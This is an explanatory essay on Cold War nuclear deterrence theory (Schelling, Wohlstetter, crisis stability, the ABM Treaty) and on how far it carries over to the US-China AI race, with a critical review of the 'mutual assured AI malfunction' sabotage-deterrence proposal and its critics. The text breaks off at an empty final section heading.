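# Does nuclear deterrence theory apply to an AI arms race between great powers?

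## Schelling's theory and what made nuclear deterrence stable

Nuclear deterrence theory explains how hostile states can keep each other from attacking when neither can fully protect itself. American strategists worked most of it out in the 1950s and 1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building arsenals large enough to destroy each other. Many politicians, executives and researchers now describe the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence as an arms race, and some want to manage it with Cold War ideas. Whether that can work depends on what conditions made those ideas work for nuclear weapons, and on how far the same conditions hold for AI.

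"AI arms race" covers at least three contests. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Armed forces compete to use AI in intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and drones. Governments compete over the advanced chips that both need. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of these chips to China, which has been trying to make its own. The contests overlap, but a threat or treaty that suits one may be useless in another. For example, a drone that picks its own targets is a weapon, while a frontier model is a commercial product that an army might also want.

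Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, did the most to develop the theory. Schelling came to nuclear strategy from the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled getting his central idea as a graduate student from reviews of game theory's founding book, which he had not read. He then spent five years working on American foreign aid before he could develop the idea.

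### Enemies with a common interest

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known early results concerned zero-sum games such as chess, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that international conflict is almost never zero-sum. Except in a war of extermination, both sides want to avoid some of the same outcomes, so each has reason to bargain even while it fights.

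Schelling used the term mixed-motive games for situations that combine conflict and common interest. He explained them with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win by choosing the same station, it is pure coordination. If both need to meet but each prefers a different station, they are partners and opponents at once, much like two nuclear powers that dispute control of a city but both want to avoid war. John Strachey, a former British war minister, told Schelling that he had thought conflict and common interest were separable until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*.

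Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Two games are common in arguments about arms races. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, restraint is a side's best choice if its rival also shows restraint. Here is how one side ranks the four possible outcomes of a race in each game.

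| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | second best | best |
| This side arms, the rival holds back | best | second best |
| Both arm | third | third |
| This side holds back, the rival arms | worst | worst |

Only the top two rows differ, but the consequences are large. In the prisoner's dilemma the sole equilibrium is that both sides arm. Talking does not help, because even a side that fully trusts its rival to hold back gains by arming. Avoiding that outcome requires changing the payoffs, for instance with an agreement that punishes cheating. The assurance game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both arm, and both sides prefer the first. But they may still arm if they doubt each other. Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states have no world government to enforce their bargains, so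 a policy that works when others cooperate may bring disaster when they do not. A state that wants only safety may therefore arm, and frighten a neighbour that also wants only safety into doing the same.

When a game has several equilibria, the players need a way to settle on one, often without being able to talk. Schelling tested this on an informal sample of people. He told them to meet a stranger in New York City on a given day, with no place or hour agreed. More than half picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them picked noon. His sample came from New Haven, where the trains ran to Grand Central. When asked to name heads or tails and match an unseen partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Heads stands out, though logic doesn't favour it, and each player expects the other to notice. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and thought that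 enemies find the limits of a war the same way. Two armies can both stop at a river or an old border without ever having discussed it.

Complete non-use of nuclear weapons is a limit of this kind, because everybody can recognize it without negotiating which weapons are small enough to allow. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and said that nobody he knew could have imagined it.

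### Threats and the power to bind oneself

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. A state can threaten to hurt the attacker afterwards (deterrence by punishment) or make the attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial). Walls and guards deter burglars by denial, while the threat of jail deters them by punishment. Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers was almost entirely by punishment, since neither had a defense that would stop the other's missiles.

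In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of the 1966 book, Schelling distinguished this power to hurt from brute force. Brute force is used to take something, and it works as well against a flood as against an army. The power to hurt works only on someone who has something to lose and can avoid losing it by complying. It is most successful when it isn't used, because the other side changes its mind to avoid harm still to come. Each threat therefore needs a matching promise. "If you attack, we will destroy you" deters only if the listener also believes "if you do not attack, we will leave you alone." A state that expects destruction either way has no reason to comply and may have reason to strike first.

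Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make someone act or stop acting, whereas deterrent threats are meant to keep someone from starting. Compellence is harder than deterrence. A driver can block a road by parking across it, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. To make a parked car move, he has to drive at it in a way he cannot call off. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, while a deterrent one can stand indefinitely. And a state that gives in to a compellent threat does so publicly, whereas one that gives in to a deterrent threat can say it never meant to attack. Anne-Marie Slaughter, in her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, applied the distinction to the South China Sea. She argued that American warships sailing past China's artificial islands may deter China from firing on ships, but that periodic patrols could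 never compel it to stop building islands.

A threat can be hard to believe if carrying it out would also hurt the country making it. Some of these threats are believable on their own, such as a threat to fight an invader. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had redone the calculations the night before to check that this was the right policy. A promise to start a nuclear war on behalf of an ally is harder to believe. Schelling's answer was commitment, which means giving up one's own freedom to back down so that others believe the threat or promise.

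Schelling used the sale of a house to show how a bargainer can gain by limiting his own options. A buyer values the house at $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller won't believe him if he says that is his limit. So the buyer makes a binding, recorded bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than he thinks the house is worth, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. American soldiers in West Berlin similarly made the American promise to defend the city more credible. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but a Soviet attack would have had to kill them, and a president could hardly have ignored their deaths.

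Commitment carries risks. The other side must learn of it in time. Schelling noted that if two parties bargain by post and each mails a binding final offer before the other's arrives, both are stuck with incompatible demands. A commitment may also be weaker than it looks. If a buyer commits himself by betting a third party that he won't pay above a certain price, for instance, the seller could find the third party and pay him a little to cancel the bet.

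States also learn about each other's intentions from costly signals, which are acts that a state with different intentions would not find worthwhile. Weapons can serve as such a signal. If a country spends its budget on missiles that are too inaccurate to hit its rival's missile silos but hidden well enough to survive an attack, it gives up much of its chance to win by surprise, which a country planning to strike first would not do.

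### The threat that leaves something to chance

Commitment could not make every threat credible. Few Soviet leaders would have believed that Washington would deliberately start a nuclear war over a blocked road into Berlin. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead. For example, if one of two people in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip us both in," the other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might capsize even if he doesn't want it to, which gives the other a reason to row.

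Schelling described an idealised version of such a threat, a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day with a small, known chance of setting off total war, and the owner cannot switch it off until the other side complies. If the danger is 1 per cent a week, the cumulative chance of war is just under 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. Either side might put up with that risk for a week, but neither will want to do so for a year, so pressure grows on the side that can end it by making a tolerable concession. For compellence, a small probability is better than a large one, because the owner shares the risk from the moment the box starts and the rival needs time to comply.

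Brinkmanship means putting pressure on a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), the word came from Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, who used it in 1956 to attack Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Schelling took the idea more seriously than Stevenson did. He wrote that the brink is a curved slope that gets steeper further down, not a sharp edge where a man can stand safely and decide whether to jump. A man on the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag along the man roped to him.

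On this view, a small Western force in Europe could deter Moscow without being able to win. Any fighting there would have started a process that nobody fully controlled, with false alarms, garbled orders, and officers acting on delegated authority. The prospect of that process could deter Moscow even if it doubted that the United States would deliberately choose war. But a risk frightens a rival only if it is real, so a state that relies on brinkmanship often enough should expect a crisis to end in war eventually.

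### How two peaceful states can end up at war

Brinkmanship uses the danger of unintended war. The other half of Schelling's work was about reducing that danger, and it starts with the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and shooting first then looks like self-defence.

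Schelling (1958) modeled this as a game in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. A simplified version uses invented numbers for one side's losses. Each side either waits or strikes, and both sides are in the same position.

| This side's choice | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 |
| Strike, when both sides' forces are vulnerable | −2 | −6 |
| Strike, when both sides have secure second strikes | −9 | −10 |

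In the first case, both sides' forces are vulnerable. Peace, worth 0, is the best outcome for both, so this is an assurance game, and neither side wants to attack a rival it trusts. But a side that strikes a waiting rival loses only 2, because the blow destroys most of the weapons that could hit back, while a side that waits and is struck loses 10. If both strike, each loses 6. If the rival strikes with probability *p*, waiting is worth −10*p* on average and striking is worth −2(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or −2 − 4*p*, so waiting is better only while *p* is below 1/3. A government that puts the chance of attack at 40 per cent expects to lose 4 by waiting and 3.6 by striking, so it strikes even though it never wanted a war. Acting first because one expects the rival to act soon is called preemption.

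Under Schelling's general rule, waiting is right as long as the odds of an attack (the chance that it comes divided by the chance that it does not) are lower than the ratio of the loss from attacking by mistake to the loss from waiting by mistake. Here, attacking by mistake loses 2 (−2 instead of 0) and waiting by mistake loses 4 (−10 instead of −6). The threshold is therefore odds of one to two, or a probability of one third.

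If both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning they can retaliate devastatingly after a surprise attack, striking a waiting rival yields −9 because the rival still retaliates. If the rival strikes, both choices yield −10. Waiting is therefore worth −10*p*, as before, and striking is worth −9 − *p*, so waiting is better whenever *p* is below 1. Even a government that is 90 per cent sure of an attack does better to wait (−9 against −9.9). A rumour or a bad radar reading is no longer a reason for war, because a government that waits and is attacked ends up no worse off than if it had also struck. This holds even if neither government has become more trusting or peaceful.

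Strategists call the result crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The standard counter-example is 1914, when countries mobilised their army reserves by rail. Schelling stressed in *Arms and Influence* that this process was hard to stop once it had started. Stopping it was also dangerous. In his account, the worst confrontation is one in which each side expects to win if it is quick and to lose if it is slow.

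Schelling found that two calculating players with perfect knowledge of the odds do not gradually raise each other's alarm, though he had expected them to. In his model, each side had a fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or accident. An attack was justified only if this basic danger was great enough by itself, and worrying about the other side's worries added nothing. When the chance was 20 per cent on each side, peace was worth less but waiting was still the best choice for both. At 80 per cent each, the game became a prisoner's dilemma and both attacked.

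The spiral returns when the two sides have to rely on warning systems. Any such system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and for a given budget, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. A side that grows more afraid will set its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both end up with systems that are too sensitive. They would gain from an agreement to relax the settings, but these lie largely in orders about how to interpret evidence, which inspectors cannot see. Schelling proposed measures that outsiders could observe. A state could make its own forces visibly less capable of surprise attack, or even pay for its rival's warning system.

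### Weapons that can wait

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, challenged the common 1950s assumption that having nuclear weapons was enough to produce the stable version of this game. Robert Oppenheimer had compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, and commentators took the stalemate for granted. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the weapons left after the enemy's worst attack, and that these may be very few.

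He examined a journalist's claim that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if the ten bombers were at separate bases, in the strongest shelters anyone could build, the chance that at least one would survive an attack on that scale was about one in a million. Spreading bombers over more bases also favored the attacker. A single missile costing $16 million might destroy a squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years for aircraft and support. Even allowing for misses, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

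Surviving an attack was only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force also had to run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that might be sheltered. A system that failed at any one hurdle was worthless. Submarines, for example, were good at surviving but bad at receiving orders. Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence was possible but would take continual effort, because the technology kept changing.

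He also disputed the belief that no sane government would ever start a nuclear war. Deterrence depends on how a government compares the risks of attacking with the risks of not attacking, so a threat works only if the rival finds its future at peace bearable. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders thought that they could keep their losses below that figure, and that doing nothing meant losing their satellite states or suffering an American attack, a surprise attack might look like the smaller risk.

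In the following years both superpowers bought forces that met most of Wohlstetter's tests, including hardened silos and especially submarines. Schelling concluded that weapons that can only kill civilians are safer than weapons that can destroy other weapons, because a missile that cannot hit the enemy's missiles gives its owner no reason to strike first. Many people still find this perverse. By the same reasoning, an American should welcome an undetectable Soviet submarine, because its crew doesn't need to hurry and its government doesn't need to fear a disarming attack. Schelling compared the balance of terror, in which each side can destroy the other whoever strikes first, to the old custom of exchanging hostages, though the hostages now stayed at home. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, became the name for both the condition in which each side has a second-strike capability and the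 doctrine of maintaining that condition.

More weapons could make such a balance steadier, up to a point. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country owns 200, an attacker needs slightly more than 200 to cut it below 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, because it has to fire at each missile twice, and if it owns 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. A rival that cheats on a treaty by hiding a few hundred missiles could therefore become dominant when numbers are low, but could not hide enough to do so when they are high. A country with plenty of survivable missiles can let its rival pull somewhat ahead without panic, and can stop building. This is called arms-race stability, meaning that no side gains by building more. The point at which more weapons stopped helping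 was debatable, and Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) were already asking in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* whether large numbers of hardened missiles would amount to "overkill".

This changed what people meant by arms control. Disarmers had wanted fewer weapons, starting with the most horrible. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated cooperation with an enemy as part of military strategy. Their definition of arms control became the most widely used, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). It lists three interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Reducing the number of weapons might or might not serve these interests.

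### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Missile defence was the hardest test of this reasoning, because shooting down missiles aimed at one's own cities seems so innocent. *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems* (Rothenberg, 1967) examines how forces and strategies shape each other. The weapons that two rivals have built make some strategies sensible and rule out others. A partial missile defence favours striking first.

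To see why, suppose, using invented figures, that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100. The defence makes little difference against a full surprise attack, because 900 warheads still arrive. But if one side attacks first and leaves the other with only 80 warheads, its defence may stop them all. A defence too weak to stop a full attack can therefore still protect a country that strikes first. In the game above, the loss from striking a waiting rival falls from 9 back towards 2, and the level of fear at which a country would attack moves back towards its earlier value. The rival can restore the balance by building more missiles, so defences also threaten arms-race stability.

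The argument does not apply to every defence. Schelling thought an even chance of saving Chicago was discouraging, but that a defence that preserved a good part of the retaliatory force would be worth having, because it would make a first strike less attractive. Not everyone accepted the argument at first. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, presented it to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, Kosygin saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people.

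Five years later Moscow had changed its position, and in May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each country two sites, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences. The permitted sites fit the theory fairly well. A defended silo field protects retaliation, a defended capital helps to protect the people who would order it, and 100 interceptors could not have saved either country from a full attack. For verification, meaning checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, each side relied on its own satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what those satellites were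 meant to observe. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller powers.

### Seven conditions

Historians and psychologists have questioned how closely Cold War leaders followed this theory. But it describes fairly precisely when such a balance could be stable, and its conditions can serve as a checklist for judging another technology.

1. Few identifiable players. Each side has to know whom to threaten and whose promises count. Schelling noted that two rivals have less reason to relax their alarms if either also expects attack from somewhere else.
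2. A harm that a state can threaten and withhold. If the damage comes whatever the rival does, the rival has nothing to gain by complying.
3. Survivable retaliation. Enough of the means to hurt must outlast a surprise attack, along with the people and the communications needed to use them.
4. Visible forces. Rivals must be able to see roughly what the other has, or a threat will not register and an agreement cannot be checked. They must not see too much, since a submarine whose position is known is a target. The nuclear powers could count each other's submarines in port and then lose them at sea.
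5. Attribution. The victim has to know who struck. Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian strategist whom Schelling cited, worried that a third party might start a war between two others with an attack of ambiguous authorship.
6. Central control. A government must be able to order its forces to act and, just as much, to hold back. A driver can frighten another driver into giving way, as Schelling remarked, but the threat of a collision does nothing to a car with nobody in it.
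7. A point beyond which more weapons bring no advantage. Once each side could destroy the other after suffering the worst, a bigger arsenal bought little, and a side that was behind could afford to stay there.

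## The case that deterrence carries over as a mutual threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known attempt to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. It describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which no state tries to dominate the others through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

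The paper predicts that great powers will threaten each other's most ambitious AI projects whether or not anyone plans it. It recommends that they turn these threats into an orderly standoff with rules that both sides understand. Sabotage is one part of its strategy, which also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and strengthening America's own AI industry.

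### Why a rival's project would invite sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state is about to build it and its rivals are not, they have reason to fear the result whether or not that state can control the system. If it can, it may gain a decisive advantage, large enough to dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. If it loses control, the system may harm everyone. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure other states. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances about peaceful use, and that even America's allies would have to worry about loss of control.

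The most plausible route to such a lead is automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human input. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that any country will pull far ahead, since China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once the leader's AI systems do research at machine speed, and that no state can base its security on the hope that this won't happen.

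The next step in the argument is that large AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies had weak security when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote, and the supply chain for the best chips was fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on developing its AI.

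States with a motive and the means will then interfere. At first this takes little political courage, because intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. A government that foresees the interference should conclude that a bid for dominance will be expensive and will fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects something like this, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise describes a standoff of threatened sabotage as a possible default, though one that is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can disrupt them.

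### The ladder and the rules

The proposed response to a threatening AI project is an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Physical attack is a last resort. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, gives two reasons for having a ladder. The rival gets several chances to back down, and the saboteur can find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

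Hendrycks and colleagues add measures to make the standoff steadier:

- Governments discuss the ladder in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.
- Companies build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.
- States do not harden their AI projects against sabotage, for instance by moving them deep underground.
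- Governments distinguish ordinary AI services from projects that aim at dominance, and leave the former alone.
- Inspectors, with help from AI tools, check what the data centres are doing.

Like the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence, the rule against hardening deliberately leaves each side exposed. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay goes further, suggesting that a state could threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to build a large underground data centre.

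This rule is in tension with the strategy's other aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because leaving a project open to foreign sabotage means leaving some of the weaknesses that thieves could use to steal its models. In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that a government that wants MAIM to work should avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can use cyberattacks has less need of missiles. No government has yet accepted such a trade-off for its most valuable technology, and companies with commercial secrets would presumably resist it.

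### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM is meant to work mainly by denial, whereas nuclear deterrence worked by punishment. Rivals threaten to make a bid for dominance fail, and they act before it succeeds, while a nuclear power would retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and say that objections based on the conditions for MAD therefore miss the point. In their view, MAIM needs no second strike because it doesn't rely on retaliation. It also needs no attribution, because a government that expects its project to fail has reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure. Their aim is also more modest. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century, while MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can agree on an arrangement they can verify better.

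Here is how the proposal fares against the seven conditions that made the nuclear balance stable.

| Condition | How far MAIM meets it |
|---|---|
| Few identifiable players | Partly: the United States and China lead, but Russia or another state could also carry out sabotage |
| A harm that a state can threaten and withhold | Yes, if the sabotage stops when the project stops |
| Survivable retaliation | Unnecessary for denial, but nuclear retaliation still protects the state that suffers the sabotage |
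| Visible forces | Disputed |
| Attribution | Unnecessary for denial, necessary for sending a message |
| Central control | Partly: governments control the sabotage, while companies run most of the projects |
| A point beyond which more brings no advantage | No: the fear of an ever-growing lead is the reason for the threat |

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution is only half right. If sabotage is certain to ruin the project, it doesn't matter who did it. But they also want early, mild attacks to serve as warnings that a rival has crossed a line, which works only if the rival knows who attacked. A company whose training run fails for no visible reason may blame its own engineers, and a government that suspects sabotage but can't identify the culprit doesn't know whom to negotiate with. Attribution is therefore necessary for the milder attacks, where secrecy is most useful to the attacker.

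Under MAIM, denial carries much the same risk of escalation as punishment, because a state denies its rival success by attacking something on the rival's own territory. MIRI notes that strategists generally consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, but their standard examples are defensive, such as giving weapons to an ally that fears invasion.

MAIM is also partly compellence, Schelling's word for threats meant to make someone stop. A threat to sabotage automated AI research is a deterrent as long as the other side has not begun that research. But AI companies automate their research gradually, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most of the leading ones are planning to automate it fully. Once a project is under way, the threat becomes a demand to stop, which needs a deadline and forces the other side to give way in public. Wildeford and Delaney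 expect that American politicians would attack such a concession as weakness and as giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests that Washington might avoid this by saying it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety.

The threat also needs a matching promise, as threats do in Schelling's theory. The American government has to believe that if it halts its project, China will not carry on alone. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, but that a China frightened enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own work. That willingness is plausible if China fears any superintelligence, but if it fears only an American one, it has good reason to keep building its own.

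### What a state loses by trying

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the paper within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the RAND Corporation. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state. The state would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or pressed on and was sabotaged, so it may as well press on.

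Suppose a government would gain *G* by winning the race and lose *L* if it tried and sabotage stopped it, both compared with holding back. If the chance that sabotage succeeds is *s*, trying is worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *sL*. When *L* is zero, as in the RAND objection, trying is worthwhile for any *s* below 1. If *G* is 100 and *L* is 10 (invented figures), sabotage must succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time to deter. If *L* is also 100, a little over 50 per cent is enough.

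A state can therefore strengthen the threat by making sabotage nearly certain to work or by adding harm beyond the loss of the project. MIRI doubts that the first is possible. It regards the second as dangerous because it means attacking things unrelated to AI, which turns MAIM into deterrence by punishment. The higher the stakes that MAIM's supporters describe, the larger *G* becomes and the harder deterrence is. But a risk-averse government may refuse a gamble that looks good on average if it will probably end in the loss of a huge investment and perhaps a war.

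Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races regardless. If rivals tie the threat to the riskiest methods, above all automated AI research, a racing state has a reason to use safer ones. It must also spend money and effort on protection, which slows it down. And a state that hardens its sites, refuses inspections and ignores mild sabotage gives its rivals ample evidence of its intentions, which they can use to justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting all this would race whatever the consequences.

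The first part of this reply is the most persuasive because it reduces what a state has to give up. The RAND objection assumes that stopping means losing the whole programme. If the threat covers only automated AI research, a state can comply and keep the rest of its AI industry, whereas defiance risks data centres that also serve paying customers. *L* is then well above zero. The argument holds only if governments can separate the forbidden research from ordinary development, which is hard even for the developers and harder for a rival.

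The claim about intentions is weaker. Hardening is a poor signal of aggression, because a peaceful state also has good reasons to protect its data centres from spies, criminals and foreign attack. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, has since proposed in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it with a first strike. An American government that did this for defensive reasons would look like one preparing to dominate, by the standard in the reply. This is the security dilemma that Jervis described, in which one state's precautions frighten another.

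### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear retaliation, which was almost certain to succeed. A missile that reaches a city destroys it, but an attack on an AI project may fail, and even if it succeeds, the damage may not last, because the owner can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Developers may also learn to spread training over many sites or put it in places that are hard to attack. The RAND critics argue, in Mazarr's restatement, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

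There is a little evidence on how well sabotage works. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is the most famous sabotage of a strategic technology, yet MIRI estimates that it reached about 11 per cent of the machines it could have affected. MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments. The American and Chinese players commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. The sample is small and the players faced no real consequences, but it is believable that the race would continue under permanent low-level sabotage.

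However, delaying a rival can be enough. The danger to a state comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's, as the comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out. If China is six months behind and sets the American project back by six months, it has closed the gap without stopping the project. By the same reasoning, stealing the leader's model counts as a kind of sabotage, because it also narrows the gap. But both sides can do this, and if each delays the other by six months, the gap stays the same.

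In the comment, the supporters accept that limited visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than MAD, but they argue that neither is a serious problem while security is poor and frontier data centres are few. Those were the conditions in 2025, and they may change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race for AI dominance, says that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the lower rungs of the ladder. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. The rule against hardening is meant to prevent this, so MAIM depends on that rule more than on any other.

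### Whether a leader would carry out the threat

Even a workable attack deters a rival only if the rival believes it will be carried out. A rival with nuclear weapons may doubt this, because it could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer the possibility of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. The United States could encourage that preference by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

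Under Schelling's theory, the United States has the advantage in such a contest, because it is making a deterrent threat ("do not attack our data centres") while its rival is making a compellent one ("shut down your project"), which is generally harder to make work. If both governments bind themselves to their threats, they end up deadlocked, like two bargainers who each post a final offer before receiving the other's.

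Taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect near-total disempowerment from an American superintelligence. If so, Delaney puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at about 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war at about 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives roughly 25 per cent, so the whole chain is unlikely even though each step is likely. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the steps are less independent than the multiplication assumes. As Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

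The reasons behind the estimates are more useful than the numbers. China might attack because governments usually put their own survival above everything else, and it is hard to see how the United States could bind itself not to use a decisive advantage after gaining one. But China may think it can stay close enough by copying or stealing American models, in which case it would not need to risk an attack. It is just as uncertain how the United States would respond to a Chinese threat. Most American voters would rather avoid a nuclear war than achieve world dominance, but Washington might dismiss the threat as a bluff because many of Beijing's past "final warnings" led to nothing.

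Hendrycks and Khoja make three replies to doubts about whether states would be willing to use sabotage. First, they argue that sabotage is self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance, in response to critics at RAND who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Second, they expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Third, they argue that a threat can work without a precise limit on what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies.

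That last example also counts against them. If an imprecise nuclear threat has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep them from attacking American data centres. Their comparison between MAIM and American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme counts against them too, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. MAIM depends on whether a state would do the same to a country that has hundreds or thousands of them.

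There is now some evidence on norms. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes on how human-level AI might affect the rivalry with China. At an online event a week later, Stokes called on the American government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and physical measures against China's progress, according to *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026), a hostile commentary from Aliran, a Malaysian reform group. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the measures included strikes on Chinese data centres. A former official can evidently now raise the idea in public, as Hendrycks and Khoja predicted. But MAIM requires Washington both to be willing to strike Chinese sites and to leave its own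 sites open to Chinese sabotage.

The escalation ladder is the best answer to doubts about whether a state would carry out its threat, because it doesn't require a leader to choose war. Like someone rocking the boat in Schelling's example, a state that moves from deniable sabotage to open cyberattacks gradually raises the danger for both sides, and shows its seriousness by accepting that danger. This threat is easier to believe than one of a sudden missile strike. But like all brinkmanship, it may eventually lead to war if used repeatedly.

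### Whether the race or MAIM is the source of the danger

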